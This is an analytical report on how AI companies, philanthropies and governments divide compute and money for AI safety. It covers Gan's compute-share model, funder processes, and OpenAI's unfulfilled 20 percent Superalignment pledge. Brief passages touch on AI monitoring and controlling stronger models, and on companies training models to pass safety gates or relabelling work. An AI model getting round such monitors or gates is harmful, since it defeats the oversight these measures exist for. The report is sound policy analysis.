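The table shows what one more percentage point of compute for safety would do once the safety share is 14.8 percent. It converts Gan's hazard figures into percentage points of risk.

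| Source of the compute | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Service customers lose | Fall per 1% of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Research, if customers can use none of it | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Taking safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from research in the first case, and the reverse is true in the second. The losses are equal if customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after completion. If customers would get more than that, the regulator should take the next percentage point from them. Otherwise it should come from research.

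The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much freed compute customers can use |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Pace depends on compute to the power 0.3 | 98.2% | Research |
| Pace is proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
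| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Value of service rises with compute to the power 0.25 | 239.9% | Research |
| Value of service rises with compute to the power 0.75 | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of service | 106.5% | Research |

A threshold above 95 percent means that taking compute from research does less harm even if customers could use every freed chip. Most of these changes affect either the harm from delay or the harm from taking compute from customers. When research has a large share, for example, losing one point causes little delay because it is a small part of that share. When the value of service levels off quickly, customers already have much of what they need, and taking away compute they have hurts them more than making them wait for extra.

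As safety budgets grow, a larger share of the compute should come from research, for a similar reason. Each cut leaves customers with less compute, so the next cut does more harm. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their service, research is the better source, whatever happens afterwards. If customers could lose 69 percent, the best twelve-stage rule that takes nothing from research would leave a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Also cutting research, mostly near the start, would lower that chance to 21 percent.

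At the main budget, though, the source of safety compute matters much less than the timing. Spending early lowers the risk by 6.7 points. Also allowing cuts to research lowers it by less than one further point, even when customers can't use any of the freed compute. The source becomes important when research takes a much larger share of compute than in the baseline. When that share is 65 percent, allowing cuts to research lowers the risk by 8.5 points.

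### What Anthropic's accounts imply

With the other baseline values unchanged, taking compute from research gives up less than taking it from customers in every case once research's share of compute exceeds 64 percent. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should now come from capability research, slowing it down, rather than from customers who already want more compute than they can get.

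The accounts support this less firmly than the 73 percent figure suggests. Subtracting the earlier estimates for free access and safety research leaves about 62 percent, just under the threshold, and subtracting everyday use by staff would lower the share further. The share would be higher if the cost of serving customers includes large expenses besides compute. Other companies also fall both above and below the threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025.

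A wrong choice near the line would do little harm, however, because the losses from taking compute from customers and from capability research are almost equal there. The choice matters more at a company whose research share is 40 or 80 percent.

Evidence on prices also points towards research. In estimates of short-run demand, a 1 percent rise in the price of language-model tokens reduces use by only slightly more than 1 percent. In the model, the value of extra service then levels off very quickly, which pushes the threshold far above 95 percent. Customers may respond more strongly over several years, as they redesign their products or switch to other models, and Gan doesn't base the baseline on the short-run estimates.

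Gan also argues from Anthropic's own behaviour. The company says it is "first and foremost a research lab" and has had more demand than capacity, so it seems to value another unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn from customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which is worth less to society than to Anthropic. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would cut research compute before customer compute.

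### When slowing down raises the risk

Moving compute from capability research to safety can also make a catastrophe more likely. Slower research means more months at each level of capability, and each month carries some risk of catastrophe. The delay helps only if the company learns enough in the meantime to offset that added risk.

Suppose the cumulative hazard still ahead is 1, and staying at the present level adds 0.03 a month. At the baseline rate, a month of learning removes about 0.08 of the later hazard, so an extra month is worthwhile. If safety research is a tenth as productive, an extra month removes less than 0.01, so waiting increases the total hazard.

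Gan proves that moving compute from capability research to safety raises the risk when safety work teaches the company nothing and there is some state risk. If safety work is a tenth as productive as in the baseline, the delay to capability research is still harmful, but the benefit of the extra safety compute outweighs that harm. Taking the same compute from customers would lower the total risk more, and this holds whenever productivity is below about 16 percent of the baseline. Someone who thinks present safety research achieves almost nothing should therefore be wary of slowing capability research to free compute for it.

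The result applies to a lasting cut in research's share of compute. A complete pause works differently because the company accumulates chips while research is stopped. It then passes through the dangerous levels faster when research restarts, so an early pause can reduce the risk even if nobody learns anything during it.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies the same trade-off for technology as a whole. If a dangerous technology already exists, standing still is dangerous, though many earlier models assume it is perfectly safe. Faster development can then lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner. It can also make people richer. Because richer people gain less from another dollar of consumption and have more to lose, a planner would spend more on safety. The risk can then rise at first and later fall, which the paper compares to a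 "Kuznets curve". An earlier version (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that acceleration may raise the danger in the short run while reducing the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) considers the case where the danger from new experiments rises more than in proportion to their speed. In that case, the safest speed is limited, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

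An invented example shows why. Suppose a technological step takes one year at normal speed and 1/g years at g times that speed. Existing dangers carry a risk of 0.4 percent a year, and rushing adds 0.1g² percent a year. The total risk over the step is then 0.4/g + 0.1g percent, which comes to 0.5 percent at normal speed, 0.4 percent at twice normal speed and 0.5 percent at four times. Doubling the speed is safest. If existing dangers carried a risk of 0.025 percent a year instead, half speed would be safest.

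Gan's step risk includes no such penalty for rushing, since a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. In the model, slowing down helps only by allowing more time for learning. If hurried training is more dangerous than careful training, as seems likely, the model understates the case for taking compute from capability research.

The two papers also study different choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast all technology should advance, including the technology that protects people. A company that moves chips from capability to safety changes the mix of technology being developed, so their results in favour of speed don't show that it should keep those chips on capability work.

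### Choosing shares before knowing how well safety works

A regulator might have to set compute shares years before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is weaker than expected or its findings apply poorly to later AI models. In others, danger continues after the last milestone, or safety work also advances capability.

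The regulator picks one set of constant shares for all 13 versions. For each version, the paper calculates regret, the difference between the resulting risk and the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved by knowing the truth in advance. The regulator chooses the shares that make the largest regret as small as possible. At the main budget, if customers can use all the freed compute, those shares are 50 percent for research and 14.5 percent for safety.

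In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regulator loses little by not knowing how well safety research works. The regret is at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget and 0.28 at the larger ones. In these versions the regulator knows in advance how much lost service and delay each set of shares will cause, and the best choice within the budget stays nearly the same whether safety research works well or badly.

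The chosen shares can have low regret and still carry a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, they leave a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, although no other constant shares within the budget would have done better.

Spillover from safety work to capability is harder to plan for. When each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research would, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less service than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would use that slack to increase safety, so a regulator unaware of the spillover leaves risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher at the main budget.

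Finding out whether spillover exists would reduce this worst-case regret to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.9. So a regulator could set a safety share before knowing how productive safety research is, but should study early how much the company's safety work improves its products. This applies to constant shares and the 13 versions tested. Gan doesn't include the cost of the study or the chance that it gives a wrong answer.

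### Invented hazards and missing rivals

Nobody has measured the hazards in this model. Gan chose how much of the risk is state risk and how late it comes, and varied both. The threshold stayed between 61.8 and 65.3 percent, even when Gan also varied the assumed effect of the pause, but the risk left under the twelve-stage rule ranged from 43 to 58 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same rule lowers it to 13.8 percent, and the threshold doesn't change because every hazard shrinks by the same factor. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research is therefore less sensitive to the assumed hazards than any of the probabilities are, although it still depends on the assumptions in the table of thresholds.

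In one of the paper's checks, customers go back to 45 percent of compute after the last milestone, even though they could use more. Under this assumption, a company that delays the milestone and gives customers 93 percent in the meantime appears to serve them better than one that finishes on time. The best two-stage rule seems to cut the risk to 38.6 percent, but Gan rejects the result as spurious because most of the gain comes from this assumption about customers.

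The model also measures service with an index rather than prices or revenue, and the company's stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever it sells. In reality, a company that took a fifth of its customers' compute would probably lose revenue and might buy fewer chips later, which would slow capability research after all. A finance team would need to work out the lost sales before using the 11.5 percent budget.

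Gan, the sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, then checked all of the output. The formulas do reproduce the 4.1-month delay, the 14.8 percent safety share and the 57.7 percent risk, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic. But the paper is recent, and other economists have had little time to examine it.

For a company, the biggest omission in Gan's model is how rivals would respond. The 12-month limit represents a competitor that might overtake the company, but that competitor never reacts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model competitors but leave out customers, so every unit used for safety slows a company down. In Gan's model, a company can take safety compute from customers without falling behind, at least until the lost revenue begins to matter.

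A company acting alone has a reason to choose differently from a regulator. Lowering research from 50 to 40 percent of compute would delay completion by about five weeks, and a close rival could use that time to take the lead. Taking the compute from customers would not change release dates, so a company might prefer that even when cutting research would harm society less. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every US company to make the same cut to research, although foreign competitors would still have time to catch up.

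## How governments and philanthropic funders divide their money

Governments and charitable foundations aren't racing to release a model, so they can pay for safety work that a company has little reason to fund. But when they choose among applicants, they usually know less than a company does about which work is short of money, and they risk paying for work that would have happened anyway.

### Coefficient Giving and the cost-effectiveness bar

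Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, so actual spending will probably rise more slowly.

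A typical grant needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend).

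Some funders compare proposals with a cost-effectiveness bar, the lowest amount of good per dollar they will accept. The bar is an opportunity cost because it equals the good per dollar of the weakest grant the funder would otherwise make. Suppose six proposals cost $2 million each and would do 12, 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 units of good per million dollars. A fund with $6 million pays for the best three, so its bar is 7. A fund with $10 million pays for the best five, so its bar is 5. The smaller fund rejects the project rated 6 and the larger one accepts it, so a rejection doesn't show that a project is bad.

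Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, but it says staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its work. Small grants take more of that time per dollar. If checking a grant takes 40 hours whatever its size, 400 grants of $25,000 take 16,000 hours, while one grant of $10 million takes 40. The small grants would have to do much more good per dollar to justify the extra time. Consistent with this reasoning, most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, although that may also be because more organisations can now use such sums.

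AI safety also competes with other causes for the same donors' money. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. In 2026 it also committed $1 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Most of GiveWell's recommendations are for health programmes in poor countries.

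Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money. In its update, however, it measures progress mainly by the amounts it has committed, which it calls a proxy, and does not estimate how much the grants will reduce risk.

### Combining several people's judgments

The investor Jaan Tallinn uses a more formal procedure, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes. The S stands for simulation:

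1. Advisers, called Recommenders, estimate what another dollar would be worth to each applicant at different levels of funding. There were twelve of them in 2025.
2. They discuss the applications and adjust their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he values letting each adviser direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money to the advisers and calculates the grants.
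5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose an adviser thinks the first dollar given to organisation X is worth 10, and that each further dollar is worth steadily less, reaching zero at $1 million. For organisation Y, the value starts at 5 and reaches zero at $500,000. If the adviser directs $600,000, the equal-slopes rule gives X $550,000 and Y $50,000, because the next dollar is then worth 4.5 at either. An adviser who swapped the two curves would reverse the amounts.

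Because the process adds up the advisers' recommendations, a few enthusiasts can get an applicant funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received recommendations of $1,561,000 from one group of three advisers and only $46,000 from the main group of six. A simulated adviser with the average of everyone's views gave it nothing. A majority vote might have rejected the institute, which would be a mistake if the best projects tend to divide opinion.

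The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, although it had expected to give $10 million to $20 million. The group that favoured the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The announced budget was therefore a forecast rather than a firm limit, and strong applications may have raised the total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outsider's count, puts 86 percent of the money in AI and 7 percent in biosecurity. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

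### Small grants and near misses

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, early grants, often to individuals. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 a grant. That total is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists projects that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, which few funders do. Details were changed to protect applicants. One example is a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. The fund expected extra donations to pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality, so these examples are useful evidence of marginal return, which a list of its best successes can't provide. But the fund was asking for donations when it chose the examples,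 and the list doesn't show what the accepted projects went on to achieve.

EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million to start with. The new fund plans to accept applications at any time and typically make grants below $150,000. It expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to produce most of the benefit. EA Funds argues that organisations able to use large grants have to start with small ones, and that many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000.

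### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become much larger than any of these. It owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.8 percent of the stake's value. It had earlier committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation set no time frame.

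The OpenAI Foundation is dividing $1 billion among life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. The share for safety is unclear, because AI resilience includes protecting young users and preparing for natural disease outbreaks as well as making models safer. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that a further $50 million went to 163 community groups for purposes such as local journalism and the arts.

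In 2024 the foundation gave away only $7.6 million. About a quarter went to two safety grants: $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since closed, and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. That split is a poor guide to how the foundation will divide a budget more than a hundred times larger. The foundation has announced programmes, leaders and totals, but it has explained less to applicants about how it chooses grants than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has.

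### What a 0.01-point cut in risk is worth

Some donors set a funding threshold for safety work by asking how much they would pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The answers differ enormously, partly because people confuse what a reduction is worth with what it costs.

| Basis for the price | Calculation | Price of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a donor who could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each | 7 billion people × 1/10,000 × $5,000 | $3.5 billion |
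| Worth to the US government, at $10 million a life | 330 million people × 1/10,000 × $10 million | $330 billion |
| Cost under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption | $400 billion for 0.1 points | $40 billion |
| Cost under their better estimate | $400 billion for 0.5 points | $8 billion |
| Bar for a fund with $1 billion whose best projects would remove 0.1 points (invented) | $1 billion ÷ 10 | $100 million |

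The donor counts everyone in the world, but its price is still far below the government's because it can save a life elsewhere cheaply. Shulman and Thornley's package also covers a broader category of catastrophe than extinction.

Donors who agree on the method can still disagree on how much to pay. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or who counts future generations, would pay more than $3.5 billion. A donor might pay less for work that helps survivors rebuild, since it would save far fewer than the 7 billion people now alive, or for work that takes 20 years or more to produce results. A limited budget further lowers the most a donor should pay. A fund with $1 billion can't pay $3.5 billion, and if it can buy the same risk reduction for $100 million, it should reject projects that charge more for it.

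A planner can also use the price to work out how much a grant must reduce existential risk to justify its cost. At $3.5 billion per 0.01 percentage points, the $160 million grant to Resolution would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 220,000. At $100 million per 0.01 points, the grant would need to lower it by 1 in 6,250. Nobody can measure a change of either size, but the calculation shows how optimistic a grantmaker has to be, and applying the same price to every proposal makes the guesses easier to compare.

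### Public testing and public compute

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) budgets £60 million a year for AISI from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. The annual sum is meant to maintain current operations but is lower than the £66 million for 2025/26. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £120 million. If AISI spends that over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

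The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, received $10 million in fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years. A House bill would double CAISI's funding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it.

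Public spending on building and using AI is larger in both countries. The UK Spending Review that gave AISI £240 million also set aside £1 billion for public compute, according to Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI*. That is about £4 of compute for every £1 of AISI's budget, or £2.80 if AISI's extra £120 million is included. Pinsent Masons reports that a new supercomputer in Edinburgh could cost up to £750 million. If that comes on top of the £1 billion, the ratio could be nearly 5 to 1, even with AISI's extra money.

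The nearest US comparison is the pledge reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The total is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, or 100 times per year if the government spends it evenly over five years. The pledge covers more than compute, so the US and UK ratios aren't comparable.

These ratios are informative because both kinds of spending are public money, and a government could move some from one to the other. A ratio that rises for several years would suggest that testing isn't keeping up with the government's own AI plans.

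But a high ratio doesn't prove that a government neglects safety. Public supercomputers serve medicine and other sciences, and most of their users aren't building dangerous models. A supercomputer lasts for years, while a testing body spends much of its budget on salaries. The UK figures also overlap, because the government guarantees AISI dedicated access to public compute. Private companies build the frontier models that AISI and CAISI test, so testing would still be needed if a government bought no chips.

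The ratio is also an average, and the newest money was split much more evenly than the totals. The October 2026 package gave an extra £120 million each to AISI and Sovereign AI, the government unit that supports British AI companies. Sovereign AI's share was £60 million for investment and £60 million for buying research and development, some of it on AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives Sovereign AI's increase as £140 million, which would make the split only slightly less even.

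Giving CAISI more money might achieve little unless it also gets more authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the US government's decision to block two Anthropic models, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. Neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to act on its findings. Still, higher pay could attract better testers, and trusted results might give CAISI more influence.

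### What would have happened anyway

Governments, companies and charities also fund safety research jointly. The Alignment Project, which AISI created, has more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get compute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

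OpenAI's £5.6 million adds that much to safety research only if OpenAI doesn't cut its own safety work to pay for it and the other donors don't give less. Every outside funder has to ask what would happen without its grant. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a pooled fund, says its grantmakers investigate, among other things, how likely a project is to get funding anyway.

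Suppose a foundation gives a company $10 million for safety research, and the company responds by cutting its own safety budget by $4 million. Total safety spending rises by only $6 million, so the foundation pays about $1.67 for each additional dollar of safety work. To achieve as much per grant dollar as a project that displaced no spending, the work would have to be about 1.67 times as effective.

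The loss is larger if the company spends the $4 million on capability research. With a safety tax of 20 percent, that research would require another $0.8 million of safety work, leaving a net gain of $5.2 million.

Displacing another safety donor's money usually does less harm than displacing a company's, because the donor can spend it on another project. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that another donor would have paid the full $10 million. On average, the grant then adds $3 million to the project and frees $7 million for the other donor's next choice. If that choice does 80 percent as much good per dollar, the grant does as much good as $8.6 million in new money for the project.

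Nobody seems to have measured how much AI companies cut their safety budgets when outsiders pay for safety work, so the $4 million is only an illustration. A funder can ask for the company's planned safety budget before offering a grant, but a company that expects a grant has a reason to plan to spend less.

Giving cash to a rich developer is particularly hard to justify. Anthropic is short of chips rather than cash, so a $10 million grant wouldn't ease its main shortage. The company could accept the grant, do the agreed project and spend $10 million of its own money on something else. A grant could still be worthwhile if it bought something the company wouldn't otherwise provide, such as access for outside researchers.

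Donors' money is better spent on independent evaluators' salaries than on model access or usage credits. Evaluators need to be paid by someone other than the developers they test, so a donor who pays their salaries is less likely to replace company money. Developers already provide model access and usage credits, so a donor who bought those might save the developer money without adding any testing.

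The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, about 7 percent of METR's budget that year. But $428,000 of this was a matching pledge, which METR receives only if other donors give too. Matching can bring in new money or move donations between safety groups. If a $1 million pledge attracts $1 million in donations, of which $700,000 would have gone to other safety projects, it brings only $300,000 of new money into the field. The fund also hopes matching will make organisations less dependent on any one donor.

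### Donors with shares in AI companies

A donor who owns part of an AI company may lose money when a grant succeeds. If an evaluator funded by the OpenAI Foundation found a flaw that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation's stake would lose about $1.3 billion, which is more than the $1 billion the foundation promised to give away in a year. The foundation's board also controls OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the foundation's resilience programme.

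None of this shows that the foundation has made a bad grant. Work on biological threats or the safety of young users can help both OpenAI and the public. The conflict is greater for research that might lead to slower releases or stricter rules, or might show customers that a rival's model is safer. Applicants for that work may need another funder.

According to Anthropic's announcement of its first funding round in 2021, Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has supplied much of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested. Those investments don't show what either man owns now, which applicants and readers would benefit from knowing. Tallinn's use of advisers partly separates his grants from his investments, but he still decides how much to trust each adviser and can change the results.

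Such conflicts will probably become more common. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. Many of the new donors would presumably have made their money from shares in the companies whose risks they want to reduce. They could sell the shares before making grants, or let people without shares choose the recipients.

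Companies can have a similar influence on public bodies. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project doesn't affect which projects receive money, and AISI manages the selection through its existing process. That safeguard is useful, but a fund hoping for another donation still has a reason to please its donor. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic's ratio of costs to revenue, serving £200 million of usage would cost roughly £30 million, but the credits could still give the companies considerable influence if the lab came to depend on them.

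### Checking grants afterwards

Few funders publish forecasts of what their grants will achieve, and few publish checks of the results. A list of grants shows where money went but not whether the projects reduced any risk. EA Funds promises quarterly reports that will assess impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

If the applicants a fund narrowly accepted later did much better work than those it narrowly rejected, the money probably made a difference. But this comparison is unreliable when big successes are rare. If 1 grant in 50 produces most of the benefit, a group of 30 grants has a 55 percent chance of containing no big success.

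Forecasts of intermediate results would be easier to check. For each grant, the funder could estimate and record the chance that, for example, a frontier developer will adopt the project's method within two years. If it gave 20 projects a 60 percent chance each and only five succeeded, instead of the 12 it expected, it would have good reason to distrust its next set of forecasts.

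## Fixing a safety budget in advance and checking that it is kept

Outsiders can check a company's safety spending more easily if the company says in advance what it will spend, or what it will wait for. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made such commitments since 2023 and later changed some of them. The exact wording matters because a company can often satisfy a loosely worded commitment without doing much for safety.

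### Four kinds of rule

A fixed share gives safety a set percentage of some total. A minimum share sets only a lower limit on that percentage, so the company can spend more when a problem turns up. A gate forbids further training or release until a model meets stated safety conditions. A time delay makes the company wait a set period before taking a given step.

| Rule | What it controls | How a company could meet it on paper only | When it suits |
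|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Safety's percentage of a named total | Count ordinary work as safety, or choose a small total | Compute is growing fast and the company wants a predictable budget |
| Minimum share | The lowest percentage safety can get | Relabel work in the same way, and never go above the minimum | A regulator needs one rule for several companies |
| Gate | The conditions a model must meet before the next stage | Use weak tests, or change the conditions when a model is about to fail them | Testers can measure the danger before the decision |
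| Time delay | The earliest date for a step | Announce a delay that would have happened anyway | Reviewers need time, and outsiders can see both dates |

A company can spend its full safety share on poor projects. A gate avoids that problem because it depends on results, but nobody knows beforehand what passing it will cost.

A gate also gives the company a commercial reason to fund safety work, because passing sooner shortens a costly delay. But it also gives the company a reason to fund whatever gets a model through fastest, which may be training aimed at the test.

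A share is easier to set early. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capability. But a fixed share can be too rigid in an emergency. If a company has promised to spend exactly 5 percent of its AI budget on safety and then finds a serious flaw in its newest model, it may need to spend 8 percent that quarter. A minimum share of 5 percent would allow this.

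### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for superintelligence alignment over the next four years. This means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to act as intended. A new "Superalignment" team would lead the work.

Although the pledge is stated as a percentage, it is a fixed amount, because it counts only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' published policies, notes that OpenAI didn't define how it would measure the compute or how anyone would verify it. According to Quartz, one person close to the work said OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year.

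Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and tripled its use every year after that. The percentages below are shares of each year's compute.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
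| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |

The most generous reading gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The wording may not require the compute to be used at a steady rate. OpenAI could have saved all 20 units for the last year, when they would make up less than 1 percent of its compute.

The main evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise comes from Fortune (2024), whose unnamed sources said that the company never gave its Superalignment team the promised compute and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other leaders, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute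 held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute and reported that the team was gone by May 2024. The summary doesn't specify which total the percentage refers to.

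This evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI refused compute to the people it had put in charge of the problem and gave them far less than 20 percent. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the pledge was for alignment work, which other teams might also do, and the four years run until July 2027. If OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, 1 to 2 percent might not even be far below what the weakest reading of the pledge required in the first year. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the 2023 total and the hours used since.

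Instead, its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge in different terms in August 2024. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI after it seemingly took a*, he said that OpenAI had been committed since the previous July to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The 2023 pledge had been for a fixed amount of compute for superintelligence alignment, but the new wording covered a share of computing resources in general, for any safety effort. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 20 percent of that would be $10 billion. That is much more than the original pledge implied, but it can also include much more ordinary work. Windows Central, in its own summary, wrote "up to" instead of "at least", which would make 20 percent a maximum.

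OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. If that inference used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add only 5 percent to the total. The estimate is easily mistaken for the share of a company's resources spent on safety. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* presents 20 percent as the share of resources AI companies devote to alignment, although the article corrects this.

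"We've shifted a lot of compute," Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview that thezvi quotes. He said it went to monitoring systems as well as alignment research, but gave no figure for how much OpenAI moved that month. Without a starting figure or a total, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the shift happened or was later reversed.

### A minimum of one third

According to Gan, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a much higher minimum in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The minimum applies to research budgets, so it leaves out the cost of serving customers. Those budgets also cover staff as well as chips, so Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026 isn't directly comparable. If staff spending followed the same split,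 though, Anthropic's safety share would have to rise more than fivefold to meet the minimum.

A company can raise safety's share of its research budget to a third in very different ways. Suppose it has 64 units in capability research and 4 in safety research. It could raise safety research to 32 units or cut capability research to 8, leaving the other amount unchanged. The first option produces eight times as much safety work, while the second sharply slows capability research. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so a planner who wants one of them has to specify which.

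A third is also too large a jump for most companies to make well in one year. They would have to find people to supervise and check the extra work, and some would probably fill the gap by relabelling existing projects as safety work. A minimum that rises each year would reduce that temptation.

### Gates and who can move them

Most frontier companies' safety policies tie safety requirements to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how they name capability thresholds, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and commit the company to test whether its models are getting close. As a model approaches a threshold, the company has to protect it better against theft and limit the harm it could do once released.

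OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

These requirements have delayed OpenAI's work. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, she argues that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than impose a fixed delay. This is a good argument for gates in general,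 since six weeks may be far too long for one model and too short for another. But it depends on the standard staying the same and on testers being able to tell when a model has met it.

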